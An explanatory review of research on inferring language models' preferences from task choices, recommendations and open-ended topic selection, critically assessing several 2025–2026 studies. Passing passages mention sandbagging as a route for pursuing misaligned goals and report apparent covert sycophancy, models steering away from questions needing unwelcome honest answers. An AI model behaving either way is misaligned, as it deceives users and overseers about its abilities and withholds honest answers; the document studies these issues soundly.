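# Measuring a language model's implicit preferences through task choices and recommendations

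## What a model's choices can show about its preferences

Researchers who measure a language model's preferences use the word to mean its stable dispositions to choose one option over another. They usually give the model many choices and look for a pattern in its answers, much as an economist infers what shoppers value from what they buy. Preferences in this sense are facts about behaviour, and measuring them doesn't show whether the model feels anything about the options.

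Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model prefers hard problems to easy ones. She can ask it directly, or she can show it two mathematics problems that outside raters have graded for difficulty and tell it to pick one and solve it. The instruction doesn't mention difficulty. She repeats this with a few hundred pairs and counts how often the model picks the harder problem. If it does so in 70 percent of the pairs, and she can rule out other explanations, she has evidence of a preference without having asked the model to describe it.

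A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked, when the answer has no consequences. The reply to "How much do you like hard problems?" is an example. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, contains typical prompts of this kind. They ask the model to rate an activity from 0 (it would detest it) to 100 (it would love it), and tell it to give its own preference, not a random number.

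A revealed preference is one that a model shows through its choices. In the strict sense, the term applies only when the model must act on what it chose. The researcher's pairs meet that condition because the model has to solve the problem it picks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the strict sense and criticize an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), for not meeting it. *Alignment Revisited* compared models' answers to general questions with their answers to concrete scenarios, and called the scenario answers revealed preferences. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the matching scenario put the model in control of a trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that no model plausibly believed it was facing a real trolley, so both answers were replies to hypothetical questions.

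An implicit preference is one that a researcher infers from answers to questions about something else. The preference measured by the problem-picking test is revealed, because the model does the work it chose, and implicit, because the prompt does not mention difficulty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical cases and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. They separately asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They used both sets of answers to work out how much worse each model treated a missed illness than a false alarm, a ratio that the request for a diagnosis did not mention. When they then asked the models directly what ratio they used, every model they tested had trouble answering accurately.

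Researchers use a few kinds of prompt to study a model's preferences. A forced choice offers fixed options, usually two, and requires the model to pick one. An open choice lets the model name its own topic or activity ("Write about anything you like"). This removes the influence of fixed options, but the researcher then has to grade free-form answers. A recommendation prompt asks the model to suggest or choose something for a user, such as which of two puzzles to try at the weekend. The answer may then reflect both any preference the model has and its guess about what the user would enjoy. Nottingham's short online review of the literature lists game environments and logs of real conversations as other sources of evidence, alongside invented scenarios.

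The measured scale, here difficulty, is the property by which the researcher ranks the options to infer the model's preference. A known ordering is a ranking fixed before the test that a valid method should recover. For example, if the researcher instructs a model to favour geometry and her procedure doesn't rank geometry first, the procedure is flawed.

### From shoppers to language models

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out in papers published in 1938 and 1948. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains it with a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, and so reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson added a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a consumer who has revealed a preference for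 x over y should not on another occasion reveal a preference for y over x. Houthakker extended the test in 1950 to longer chains, so that revealing a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x also counts as a failure. Choices that contain no such cycle can be described with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the consumer prefers. In 1967 Afriat showed how to apply a slightly looser version of the test to a finite list of purchases, which is the only kind of data available in practice.

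Researchers can infer preferences from choices without assuming that the chooser has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats human preferences as states of mind, but says machines and institutions can also behave in ways that look like systematic choice. It uses the phrase "preferences reconstructed from choice" for these cases, and doesn't claim that such preferences describe mental states. The entry also includes an example of how a new option can change a choice without changing the preference behind it, a problem that applies to models as much as to people. A visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is to go home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about the friend from the offer. A model can likewise get information from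 a list of tasks about whoever wrote it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models on a large scale. They gave a model two options, A and B, described as observations about the state of the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with a single letter. The options were short sentences such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The team wrote 500 of them and tested pairs on 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They showed each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly to estimate the probability that a model would choose one option over the other. Then they fitted a utility to every option and checked how well the utilities reproduced the choices.

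Their main claim is that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Larger models chose more decisively and kept to their choice more often when the order or framing changed. A single utility ranking also accounted for more of the choices as models got larger, and the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 percent in the largest models. The team also asked questions that didn't list options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models answered these with the option that had their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

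Mazeika and colleagues rightly describe their method as mainly one of stated preference, since the model is asked which outcome it would prefer but doesn't receive it. Some of their findings still concern implicit preferences. They fitted a curve to the utility of different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this rate from many separate answers, and they note that the same model may deny any such ranking if asked outright.

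Coherence rules out random answering, since random choices among three outcomes often produce cycles, but it does not identify the disposition behind the ranking. A model that always picked the more benevolent-sounding sentence would pass every test of coherence, however it behaved when it wasn't comparing states of the world. The fit of a utility function is therefore not enough to support the talk of "value systems" in *Utility Engineering*.

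The trend toward more coherent preferences in more capable models has partly held up. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models that had to carry out what they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the probability of a cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But some of the weaker models had a strong position bias, meaning they tended to pick an option because of its place in the prompt. Without those models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which is not statistically significant with 14 models. For choices between occupational tasks, the filtered correlation was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever produces it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but the filtered figures are more relevant to whether capable models have better-ordered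 preferences about tasks. Those figures make the evidence for occupational tasks look weak.

### Why anyone measures this

One reason to measure preferences is that a model may steer conversations toward tasks it prefers, or work less hard on others, and so serve its users unevenly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) documents a similar problem in models that choose on a user's behalf, whose preferences for particular information sources sometimes overrode the content itself. Preferences also matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that a model cannot strategically pursue a misaligned goal, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), unless its preferences influence its behaviour. Some philosophers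 also think that preferences may be a basis for claims about AI welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for the system itself.

Any of these uses depends on two questions. Did the method recover a real disposition? And does the disposition matter beyond the test?

A forced choice may not reveal a preference, because the model has to pick an option even if it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested letting models say they were neutral or abstain. When models could do this while stating their preferences, the preferences they still stated agreed much better with their forced choices. When they could also abstain from the choices, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because they so often declined to take a side. At least some of the preferences that forced choices seemed to show were probably weak or absent.

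A disposition can also be real and have no effect elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices over religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Yet when the researchers tried to use the preferred outcomes to motivate better work, they found no reliable effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap. Every model put a high weight on environmental outcomes in standard preference questionnaires, but the weights inferred from the same models' moves in strategic games were substantially lower. By contrast, Yamin and colleagues found that preferences inferred from medical decisions described later actions much better than the models' own statements did. How closely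 the test resembles the behaviour being predicted seems to matter.

### The order of work

Someone who runs such a test first fixes the scale to be measured and writes down what result would count as a preference. For the researcher with the mathematics problems, that result might be that the model takes the harder problem in clearly more than half of the pairs, in both algebra and geometry. They do this before seeing any answers because a few hundred choices among varied problems will nearly always contain some pattern.

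Next she collects the options and has someone other than the model under test grade them. Graders can disagree. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models label questions on 15 features, agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 for individual features. They also caution that a measured preference for a labelled feature may really be for another feature that tends to accompany it. Hard problems, for example, tend to be longer, and many come from competitions, so she pairs problems of similar length and source that differ in difficulty.

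The researcher then writes the prompt. She chooses between a forced choice, an open choice and a recommendation, and decides whether the model must carry out what it picks. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, follows Wang and colleagues in showing two tasks with the instruction "Pick one task to complete". The model gives the letter of its choice on the first line and then does the task. The study also lets the model opt out, and the results of Mahajan and colleagues show that this decision matters. The researcher does not mention difficulty in the prompt, so that it remains an undisclosed scale. A model that can tell what she is measuring may answer that question instead.

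Before the real run, she tests the whole procedure on a known preference ordering. She can use the instruction to favour geometry, as long as she scores those answers exactly as she will score the others. If the method cannot detect a preference she put there herself, she could not conclude anything from a null result on difficulty.

In the run itself, each pair appears in both orders, so that a model that always takes the first option will pick the harder problem exactly half the time, just as a model with no preference about difficulty would. The number of prompts grows quickly with the number of options. Sixty problems make 1,770 pairs, or 3,540 prompts in both orders. *Utility Engineering* has 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, so it used an algorithm to pick the most informative comparisons instead of asking all of them.

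The researcher turns the choices into one score per problem, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the gap between two scores to the chance of choosing one option over the other. She then compares the scores with the raters' grades. If they rise together, she looks for simpler explanations, such as length or phrasing. She also repeats the test under other personas, the characters that a model can present, because *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes personas within one model as having radically different preferences.

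The remaining question is whether the scores predict anything else the model does. A researcher could assign it problems it did not choose and check whether it writes fuller or more accurate solutions to problems of the kind it tends to pick than to equally difficult problems of the kind it tends to pass over.

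## Asking a model to choose a task and carry it out

In a forced task choice, a researcher shows a model two tasks and tells it to pick one and do it. This is the most direct way to measure a revealed preference in the strict sense, because the model's choice determines what it does next. Wang and colleagues used this method on 20 models from 10 providers in three experiments published in August 2026.

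### Setting up the choice

The researcher first needs a pool of tasks. She can collect existing ones, as in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which drew 6,000 prompts from five public collections, including real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. A pool like this can reveal preferences that nobody thought to look for, but its tasks differ in many ways at once. If a model picks a short story over a proof, the reason could be the subject, the length, or that a story has no wrong answer.

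The alternative is to build the pool so that the two options differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. To find out whose benefit a model favours, *Social Priors* took 60 tasks, half creative and half tedious, and wrote several versions of each that differed only in who the work was for. In one version a user needed the result, in another a third party would use it, and in another no one would read it. The open model Qwen3-32B favoured helping the user over helping a third party by 1.57 on the scale of the fitted scores, which means odds of nearly 5 to 1. It favoured helping the user over doing work that no one would read by 2.94. Because every version used the same tasks, these differences can't come from some tasks being more attractive than others.

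The researcher then decides which task to show first. She can show every pair in both orders, or she can randomise the order for each pair, which halves the number of prompts and makes position unrelated to content on average.

Because the model writes its choice on the first line, a program can read the letter without interpreting the rest of the reply. If the model answers without reasoning first, the researcher may not need to sample a reply. *Social Priors* used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters as its first token (a token is a word or part of a word). This gives a graded measure of the preference from a single run.

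This design differs from a questionnaire because the model is told to do the task it chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) calls a single output token a revealed preference. But one of its prompts offers two options for "your annual financial portfolio", and the model has no portfolio, so its answer is strictly a stated preference. When the model has to do the task, the researcher can also check that it did what it chose. A model that writes "A" and then starts on B, or refuses both, hasn't shown a preference for A.

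Researchers sometimes stop the model before it finishes the task. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told them to choose one task from each pair and do it, but stopped each reply after the choice and a short justification. Wang and colleagues cut off the longest tasks after 300 tokens. Neither cut-off could change the choice, because the model had already written the letter of its chosen task and the prompt gave no warning. The work can only influence the choice through what the model anticipates when it reads the prompt.

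*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives tentative evidence that a model often chooses a task before it begins its reply. The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks and copied its internal activations at the marker that closes the user's turn. They pasted these into a second run that showed the same tasks in the opposite order. The model's choice flipped in 56.9 percent of 9,611 cases.

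### Separating tedium from length

Tedious tasks are often long, so a model that declines to sort 160 words might prefer to avoid tedium or might prefer short answers. Wang and colleagues separated the two preferences by offering a short and a double-length version of the same task, then comparing tedious tasks with creative ones.

The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and putting words in alphabetical order. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors, and inventing humorous expansions of real acronyms. In each trial, the model chose between a smaller and a larger number of items, from 5 or 10 up to 80 or 160. Metaphors take more words each, so their choices ranged from 1 or 2 up to 16 or 32. Each task type had five pairs of sizes with 30 trials per pair, for 150 trials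 per task type and 900 in all. The prompt gave the number of items in each option and instructed the model to pick one task and complete it. Tedium was an undisclosed scale because the prompt didn't mention it.

For each model and task type, the team fitted a curve to the probability of choosing the shorter version:

P(shorter) = σ(a + b · log₂ T)

Here T is the average number of tokens the model produced for the shorter version at that size, a and b are fitted numbers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The researchers averaged the curve's height over the model's range of output lengths, excluding the shortest and longest tenth. The tedium gap is this average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones.

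Suppose a model chooses the shorter version 80 percent of the time when the work is tedious and 50 percent of the time when the work is creative but equally long, a gap of 0.30. A model that only avoided long answers would favour the shorter version equally in both cases, for a gap of about zero.

Most models took the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models, as measured by Wang and colleagues using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. The link was fairly strong among the nine models that always reason before answering, with a correlation of 0.83. It was uncertain among the nine that answered without reasoning, where the correlation of 0.58 was not statistically significant and the rank correlation was only 0.28. The reasoning models' correlation fell to 0.56 when the team replaced the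 index with scores from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

The gap grew for different reasons in the two groups. Among models without reasoning, the more capable ones chose the short version of tedious tasks more often. The more capable reasoning models did too, but they also chose the long version of creative tasks more often. A preference for saving tokens can't explain this pattern, because it would also lead models to choose the short version of creative tasks.

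However, a preference for avoiding mistakes could also explain the gap. A model can make mistakes on all three tedious tasks, such as converting 160 temperatures, but not on the creative ones, such as inventing 160 silly acronyms, because those have no right answers. Training that penalises errors could therefore produce a gap even if tedium made no difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding interesting tasks with checkable answers, such as logic puzzles, and dull tasks with little room for error, such as copying out a list.

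Nahum and colleagues provide some support for the tedium reading. In sessions separate from the choices, they asked models to rate their motivation for single tasks from 0 to 100. Models gave low ratings to tasks in the "repetitive or exhaustive" category and tended to choose the tasks they rated higher. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. But the low-rated category includes counting to a billion, which is impossible in practice as well as tedious.

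Wang and colleagues describe tedium aversion as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't readily explain it. They point out that developers reward models for doing tedious work and have commercial reasons to want more of it. A more ordinary possible explanation is that models learn the aversion from text, since people often complain in writing about boring jobs. Nahum and colleagues asked some of the 162 people they recruited how motivated a typical person would be to do tasks from a set of 60. The models' own ratings correlated with these answers at 0.47. Wang and colleagues could not test where the preference came from because they had no access to base models, which have learned from text but have not been further trained as assistants.

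### Choosing which question to answer

The second experiment used questions in the style of Quora, a website where people post questions for others to answer. Wang and colleagues started with 537,360 real questions, had a model label and filter 40,000 of them, and picked 180 by hand. These covered nine types, such as troubleshooting, factual lookup and relationship advice, with 20 questions each. They added 20 synthetic questions of a tenth type, which they call "leisure". They paired each question with one from each of the other nine types, which made 900 pairs for every model.

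The prompt was "Which question do you prefer to answer?", and the model then had to answer the question it chose. This wording elicited a stated preference, which became a revealed preference only because the model had to answer its chosen question. The types of question were not disclosed.

The team reported scores in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of being chosen. Leisure questions came first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Concept explanation and troubleshooting came next. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments scored well below zero in all 20 models. The top and bottom types were usually more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the top type over the bottom one about 97 percent of the time.

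The models also ranked the ten types similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. For individual questions, the median was 0.63.

Wang and colleagues also analysed 514 questions, which the models themselves had labelled for 15 features. The effect of a feature is the change in a question's score when that feature moves from its lowest level to a higher one and the other 14 stay the same. The table shows four of the largest effects, pooled across models. The last column converts each effect into the chance that a model would choose the question over an otherwise identical one without the feature.

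| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Models also favoured well-written questions, questions in a distressed tone and, to a lesser degree, questions from people who seemed knowledgeable. They slightly avoided questions tied to a particular culture.

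The effects for helpfulness and harm are expected, since developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless. The third row, a feature Wang and colleagues call "uncomfortable truth", is more surprising. They interpret the result as covert sycophancy. Ordinary sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, whereas a covertly sycophantic model avoids a subject when it would have to say something unwelcome. They suggest that training made sycophancy covert after users and developers objected to open flattery.

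Models strongly avoided questions with unwelcome answers. A general reluctance to deal with emotional subjects doesn't explain this, because the models favoured distressed askers. But some of the 310 points may be due to the type of question, which is not among the 15 features. Questions with unwelcome answers are probably common in relationship advice and ethical judgment, and models avoid ethical judgments anyway. The labels are also a weakness, because models disagreed about which questions had unwelcome answers.

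The experiment also doesn't establish sycophancy. A model that chose another question hasn't flattered anyone or withheld an answer from a user. But in ordinary use, it would have no other question to choose. The important test would be to give models the questions they avoided, with no alternative, and grade the replies for honesty. Evasive replies would make the charge of sycophancy much stronger, while frank ones would mean the preference does little harm outside the experiment.

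### Choosing between jobs

For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. They took 20 tasks from each sector and paired each with one from every other sector, which made 720 pairs for each model.

Professional, scientific and technical services scored highest. Real estate scored lowest, retail trade and finance were also below zero, and manufacturing and health care were near zero. Models agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.53 for sectors and 0.46 for single tasks. They tended to agree more with models of similar strength. For some pairs the correlation was around zero or slightly negative, so an average ranking of sectors may be a poor guide to any particular model's preferences.

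Wang and colleagues find it puzzling that models avoid real estate tasks, since nothing obvious in training would cause it. The prompt may have contributed. It told models that some tasks came with reference files, which they would receive only when completing the task, and then told them to begin work immediately. A model that chose one of these tasks had to start without the files it needed. If real estate tasks need such files more often than technical tasks do, models may have been choosing tasks they could start. A researcher could check this by comparing only tasks that need no files.

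### Is the work a cost to the model?

Economists call an experiment incentive-compatible when participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. Experimenters often have a participant make many choices and then carry out one of them at random, so any insincere answer may leave her with something she likes less. Wang and colleagues claim that their design is also incentive-compatible. Models have to do the task they pick, and the team treats that task, rather than a payment, as the stake.

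The argument works if a model already has preferences about which tasks it does, but the experiment is supposed to find out whether it has them. An experimenter knows beforehand that an hour of dull work uses up human participants' time and patience, but she would need separate evidence that the work burdens a model in any way.

The financial cost falls on whoever pays for the computation. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use because they require effort from people. Running a task 20 times cost less than 40 cents, even with the most expensive model. Promising the models money in the prompt had no detectable effect on their performance.

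*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offered models rewards that they had ranked highly. It told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A direct appeal to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to do better. These experiments show that promised rewards are weak motives for models. They don't settle whether models would rather avoid the work, because a model might have a strong preference against sorting words and still not respond to imaginary money.

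The tedium experiment provides more direct evidence. Capable reasoning models increasingly chose the longer creative tasks, which they should not do if producing text were a burden in itself. Any burden would therefore have to come from particular kinds of work. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also shows that a model can avoid effort simply because a prompt describes it as doing so. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B the persona of a slacker, for whom "Effort is your enemy", and its favourite tasks came to include saying whether sharks are mammals. The work was no more burdensome to the model under this persona than before, yet it chose tasks as someone who finds work a burden would.

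Nahum and colleagues found that promising $1,000 for one of two tasks made models much more likely to choose it but had mixed effects on how well they did the work. A choice that one sentence in the prompt can change so easily is therefore weak evidence of how much effort a model will put in.

The work requirement is still useful because it makes the test resemble a real situation, in which a software agent selects a job from a list and does it, and the results describe how models behave there. But it doesn't guarantee sincerity the way a cash payment does for people. Wang and colleagues also rely on it when they argue that it matters less whether models recognised the experiment as a test and adjusted their answers. They say the choices have real consequences for the models, which again assumes that the work matters to them. Their better reason is that, for most pairs, no answer is obviously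 the right one to give an examiner. This is true of a choice between retail and real estate, but much less so of a choice between an obscene question and a polite one.

Researchers could test whether having to do the task affects the choice by running the same pairs twice, once telling the model to choose a task and do it, and once telling it only to choose. If the choices differ, the comparison also shows which preferences hold when the model has to do the task. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. It would also help to let the model decline both tasks, as *Social Priors* did, since a model that prefers to avoid all work should often decline.

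### "Leisure" or familiarity

To create the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then gave the essays to Llama 3.3 70B and asked it for a Quora question that could have prompted each one. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casual, lower-case question about what makes fungi so special. They gave Llama real Quora questions as examples and told it to vary its grammar and length so that its questions would not read like essay titles.

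Wang and colleagues count a task as leisure when its ideal answer resembles what models write when they are free to choose. Models chose these tasks over every type that humans had written. The team takes this as evidence that models prefer abstract reflection to the practical help they usually provide.

Familiarity would explain the result about equally well. A model's free writing is text it readily produces with little prompting, so a question built to elicit that text has an answer the model was already very likely to write. If models tend to pick the option whose answer comes most readily, they will choose leisure questions whatever the topic. This would still be a preference in the sense of a stable disposition to choose, but it would be for familiar answers rather than for leisure.

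Models that grade answers often favour their own, and studies suggest that the familiarity of the text explains only part of this. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a weak tendency for a judge model to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all highly familiar to the judge. On a coding benchmark, the judges still favoured their own answers, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no favouritism. On health questions the ratio was 1.03, so familiarity could account for nearly all of the effect there. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting a model's answers in another style reduced its bias toward them without removing it.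 For Llama-3.1-8B, the bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent.

These judges graded finished answers, whereas Wang and colleagues' models chose questions they had not yet answered, so the figures can't be applied directly to those choices. But they do show that familiarity is a plausible alternative to the leisure explanation for at least part of the effect.

Authorship could also explain the ranking. A model wrote the 20 leisure questions, and humans wrote the other 180. A general preference for model-written questions would produce the same ranking, though the attempt to imitate Quora's style made this less likely. The subject matter could be responsible too. The question about fungi is close to a request to explain a concept, the type of human-written question that models liked best. And questions drawn from free essays on general themes probably rarely involve obscenity, risk of harm or an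 unwelcome truth, all of which models avoid.

A better test would also have Llama write questions of the ordinary types, in the same range of styles, and take questions on leisure themes from real Quora users. The researcher could then separate the effect of subject from the effect of authorship. To control for familiarity, she would record each model's answers to both questions in a pair, measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, and keep only the pairs in which the two probabilities were about equal. If models still chose questions about memory and fungi over questions about broken printers, familiarity would no longer be a good explanation.

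## Letting a model name its own topic or activity

Before writing their "leisure" questions, Wang and colleagues had to find out what models write about when nobody gives them a subject. An open choice can show this because it doesn't limit the model to options the researcher thought of. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) invited Claude Opus 4 to talk about any topic it liked. The model often wrote about liminal spaces (places of transition) and bioluminescence, which few researchers would have included as options.

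Free answers are harder to score, however, because someone has to decide what each one is about. They also show only the model's top choice. A topic that is always its second favourite will never appear, so a topic's absence doesn't mean the model avoids it.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave Opus 4 a wellbeing questionnaire with a maximum score of 294. Its average score rose from 178 to 204 when they told it to put its answer in a code block.

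### From free answers to a menu

A researcher first writes several prompts with nearly the same meaning, because a theme that appears under only one prompt probably comes from that prompt's wording. She then samples each prompt many times, always in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The researcher also has to choose the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each and found that some behaved the same way in every run. But every run used a temperature of 0.2 or below, where models tend to repeat themselves, so three matching runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Tagliabue and Dung sampled at 1.0, which gives a better idea of how much a model's answers vary.

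Next, the researcher sorts the answers into themes. She will usually have another language model label each answer in its own words and then merge labels that mean the same thing. Coarser merging makes models look more alike, so she should decide how far to merge before she compares them. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B merge theme labels in rounds until the list stopped changing or shrank to 25. As a check, she can have people or a different model repeat the labelling. Kwon and Zou (2026) ran this check on texts from 16 open models in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, and their main findings held up.

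Counting keywords is simpler than coding answers by meaning, but it can split one theme across several keywords or miss a theme that an answer never names. Tagliabue and Dung had Claude 3.5 Haiku extract five keywords from each answer. For one prompt, Opus 4's three most common keywords were "liminal", "spaces" and "transitional", all part of the same theme. Opus 4 also hinted at contemplative subjects without naming them, which Tagliabue and Dung see as a reason to code by meaning.

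Finally, she builds a menu that includes tasks on the model's own themes and tasks on other subjects, to test whether the model still chooses those themes when it has to give up something else for them. Wang and colleagues used the leisure questions for this purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' behaviour and safety, also describes free-choice tasks.

### Three Claude models and four rooms

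In a paper revised in May 2026, Tagliabue and Dung tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent each model three prompts, each 100 times. One was "Please feel free to talk about anything you want, any topic you like." The other two asked what the model would "most like to talk about or work on", one with the phrase "if you could select anything" and the other with "if given complete freedom".

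The researchers took the two most common keywords from each prompt, which left four topics per model after removing overlaps. They put 20 letters on these topics, each a message from a user, in one room of a virtual building. Three other rooms held 20 coding problems, 20 repetitive tasks and 20 letters that criticised or belittled the model. The researchers moved the themes between rooms from session to session, so a habit of entering a particular room could not be mistaken for a preference for its contents.

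The model first toured the building and saw the opening words of every letter. It could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. It had to answer every letter it read, so these choices were revealed preferences in the strict sense.

In some sessions, the model had to pay to enter a room once it had read four letters. It received 200 coins. Entry cost 20 coins for the room with its own topics, 10 each for the coding and repetitive-task rooms, and 2 for the criticism room. In other sessions, the model earned coins for entering a room, with 2 for its own topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. Each model had ten sessions of each kind, for a total of 90.

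| Model | Condition | Letters read on own topics | Critical letters read | Own topics as share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4 | Cost | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4 | Reward | 3.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 9.8 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4 | Cost | 3.8 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4 | Reward | 2.5 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 3.7 Sonnet | Free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
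| 3.7 Sonnet | Cost | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| 3.7 Sonnet | Reward | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

The letter counts are averages per session. One of them, 4.4, comes from the paper's session records, though the paper reports it as 4.0.

Sonnet 4 had the clearest preference when the rooms were free. In all ten sessions, it started in the room with its own topics and read more letters there than in any other room. The preference nearly disappeared when the rooms charged for entry, and it reversed when the rooms paid. Confusion may explain some of the change when rooms charged, because Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops and didn't understand that one payment let it stay in a room and keep reading.

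Opus 4's preference was weaker but more persistent. When visiting rooms had costs, it still read more letters on its own topics than on anything else. Tagliabue and Dung say it also kept this preference when the rooms paid, but the evidence for that is thin. It read more critical letters than letters on its own topics in five of those sessions, fewer in four, and equal numbers in one. Its diary entries included complaints that the conversations it valued most paid the least, and in one session it stopped visiting rooms to avoid collecting coins.

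3.7 Sonnet's behaviour didn't match its stated preferences, even without incentives. AI had come up 78 times in its 100 answers to the "select anything" prompt, yet it read letters on the topics it had named at about the rate expected by chance. In four of the ten free sessions it read exactly two letters in each room, and in pilot tests it treated a mention of the total number of letters as an instruction to read all 80. Perhaps it saw the exercise as a job to finish, in which case its even reading doesn't show that it lacked a preference. When the rooms paid coins, it earned an average of 1,150 per session, enough for more than 50 entries to the criticism room, but read only about six letters there.

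Tagliabue and Dung argue that if a model keeps choosing a room that costs ten times as much as another, this suggests a strong preference. They compare the models with shoppers, who buy less of a product when its price rises. But shoppers can spend their money on something else, and the models had no other use for their coins. One payment of 20 coins also gave access to all 20 letters in the room. In the sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 never finished with fewer than 128 of its 200 coins, so it could easily afford its favourite room.

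The timing of the incentives is also a problem, because every model read its first four letters before any room charged or paid. In the reward condition, Sonnet 4 read about ten letters per session, and an average of 2.5 were on its own topics. It could have read all of those before the payments began. Counting only letters read after the first four, and attaching the price to each letter instead of the room, could fix this.

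The free sessions are better evidence, at least for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but they don't show that the topics themselves attracted the models. The other rooms contained exercises or hostility, so a model that liked open-ended discussion on any topic would also have chosen the room with its own topics. Adding a room of letters on another model's favourite topics would distinguish between these explanations.

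### What the free essays have in common

Wang and colleagues asked 20 models to write 20 essays each on any topic. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 essays, or 84 percent, as contemplative in tone. The next most common label, whimsical, applied to only 19. The models seldom wrote to inform or instruct, although users mostly ask them for that kind of writing.

The subjects varied more than the tone. Memory was the most common, with 38 essays, followed by attention, with 28. Together they made up about a sixth of the total. Silence, stillness, imperfection and the ordinary were also popular. This is a narrow range given that the models could pick any subject, but no single topic was favoured by most models.

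The figure of 84 percent also depends on a single labeller, which wrote 20 of the essays, and on the label "contemplative", which fits many personal essays. Wang and colleagues didn't collect human-written essays for comparison. If most people given the same prompt also wrote something contemplative, the result would be better evidence about the genre than about the models.

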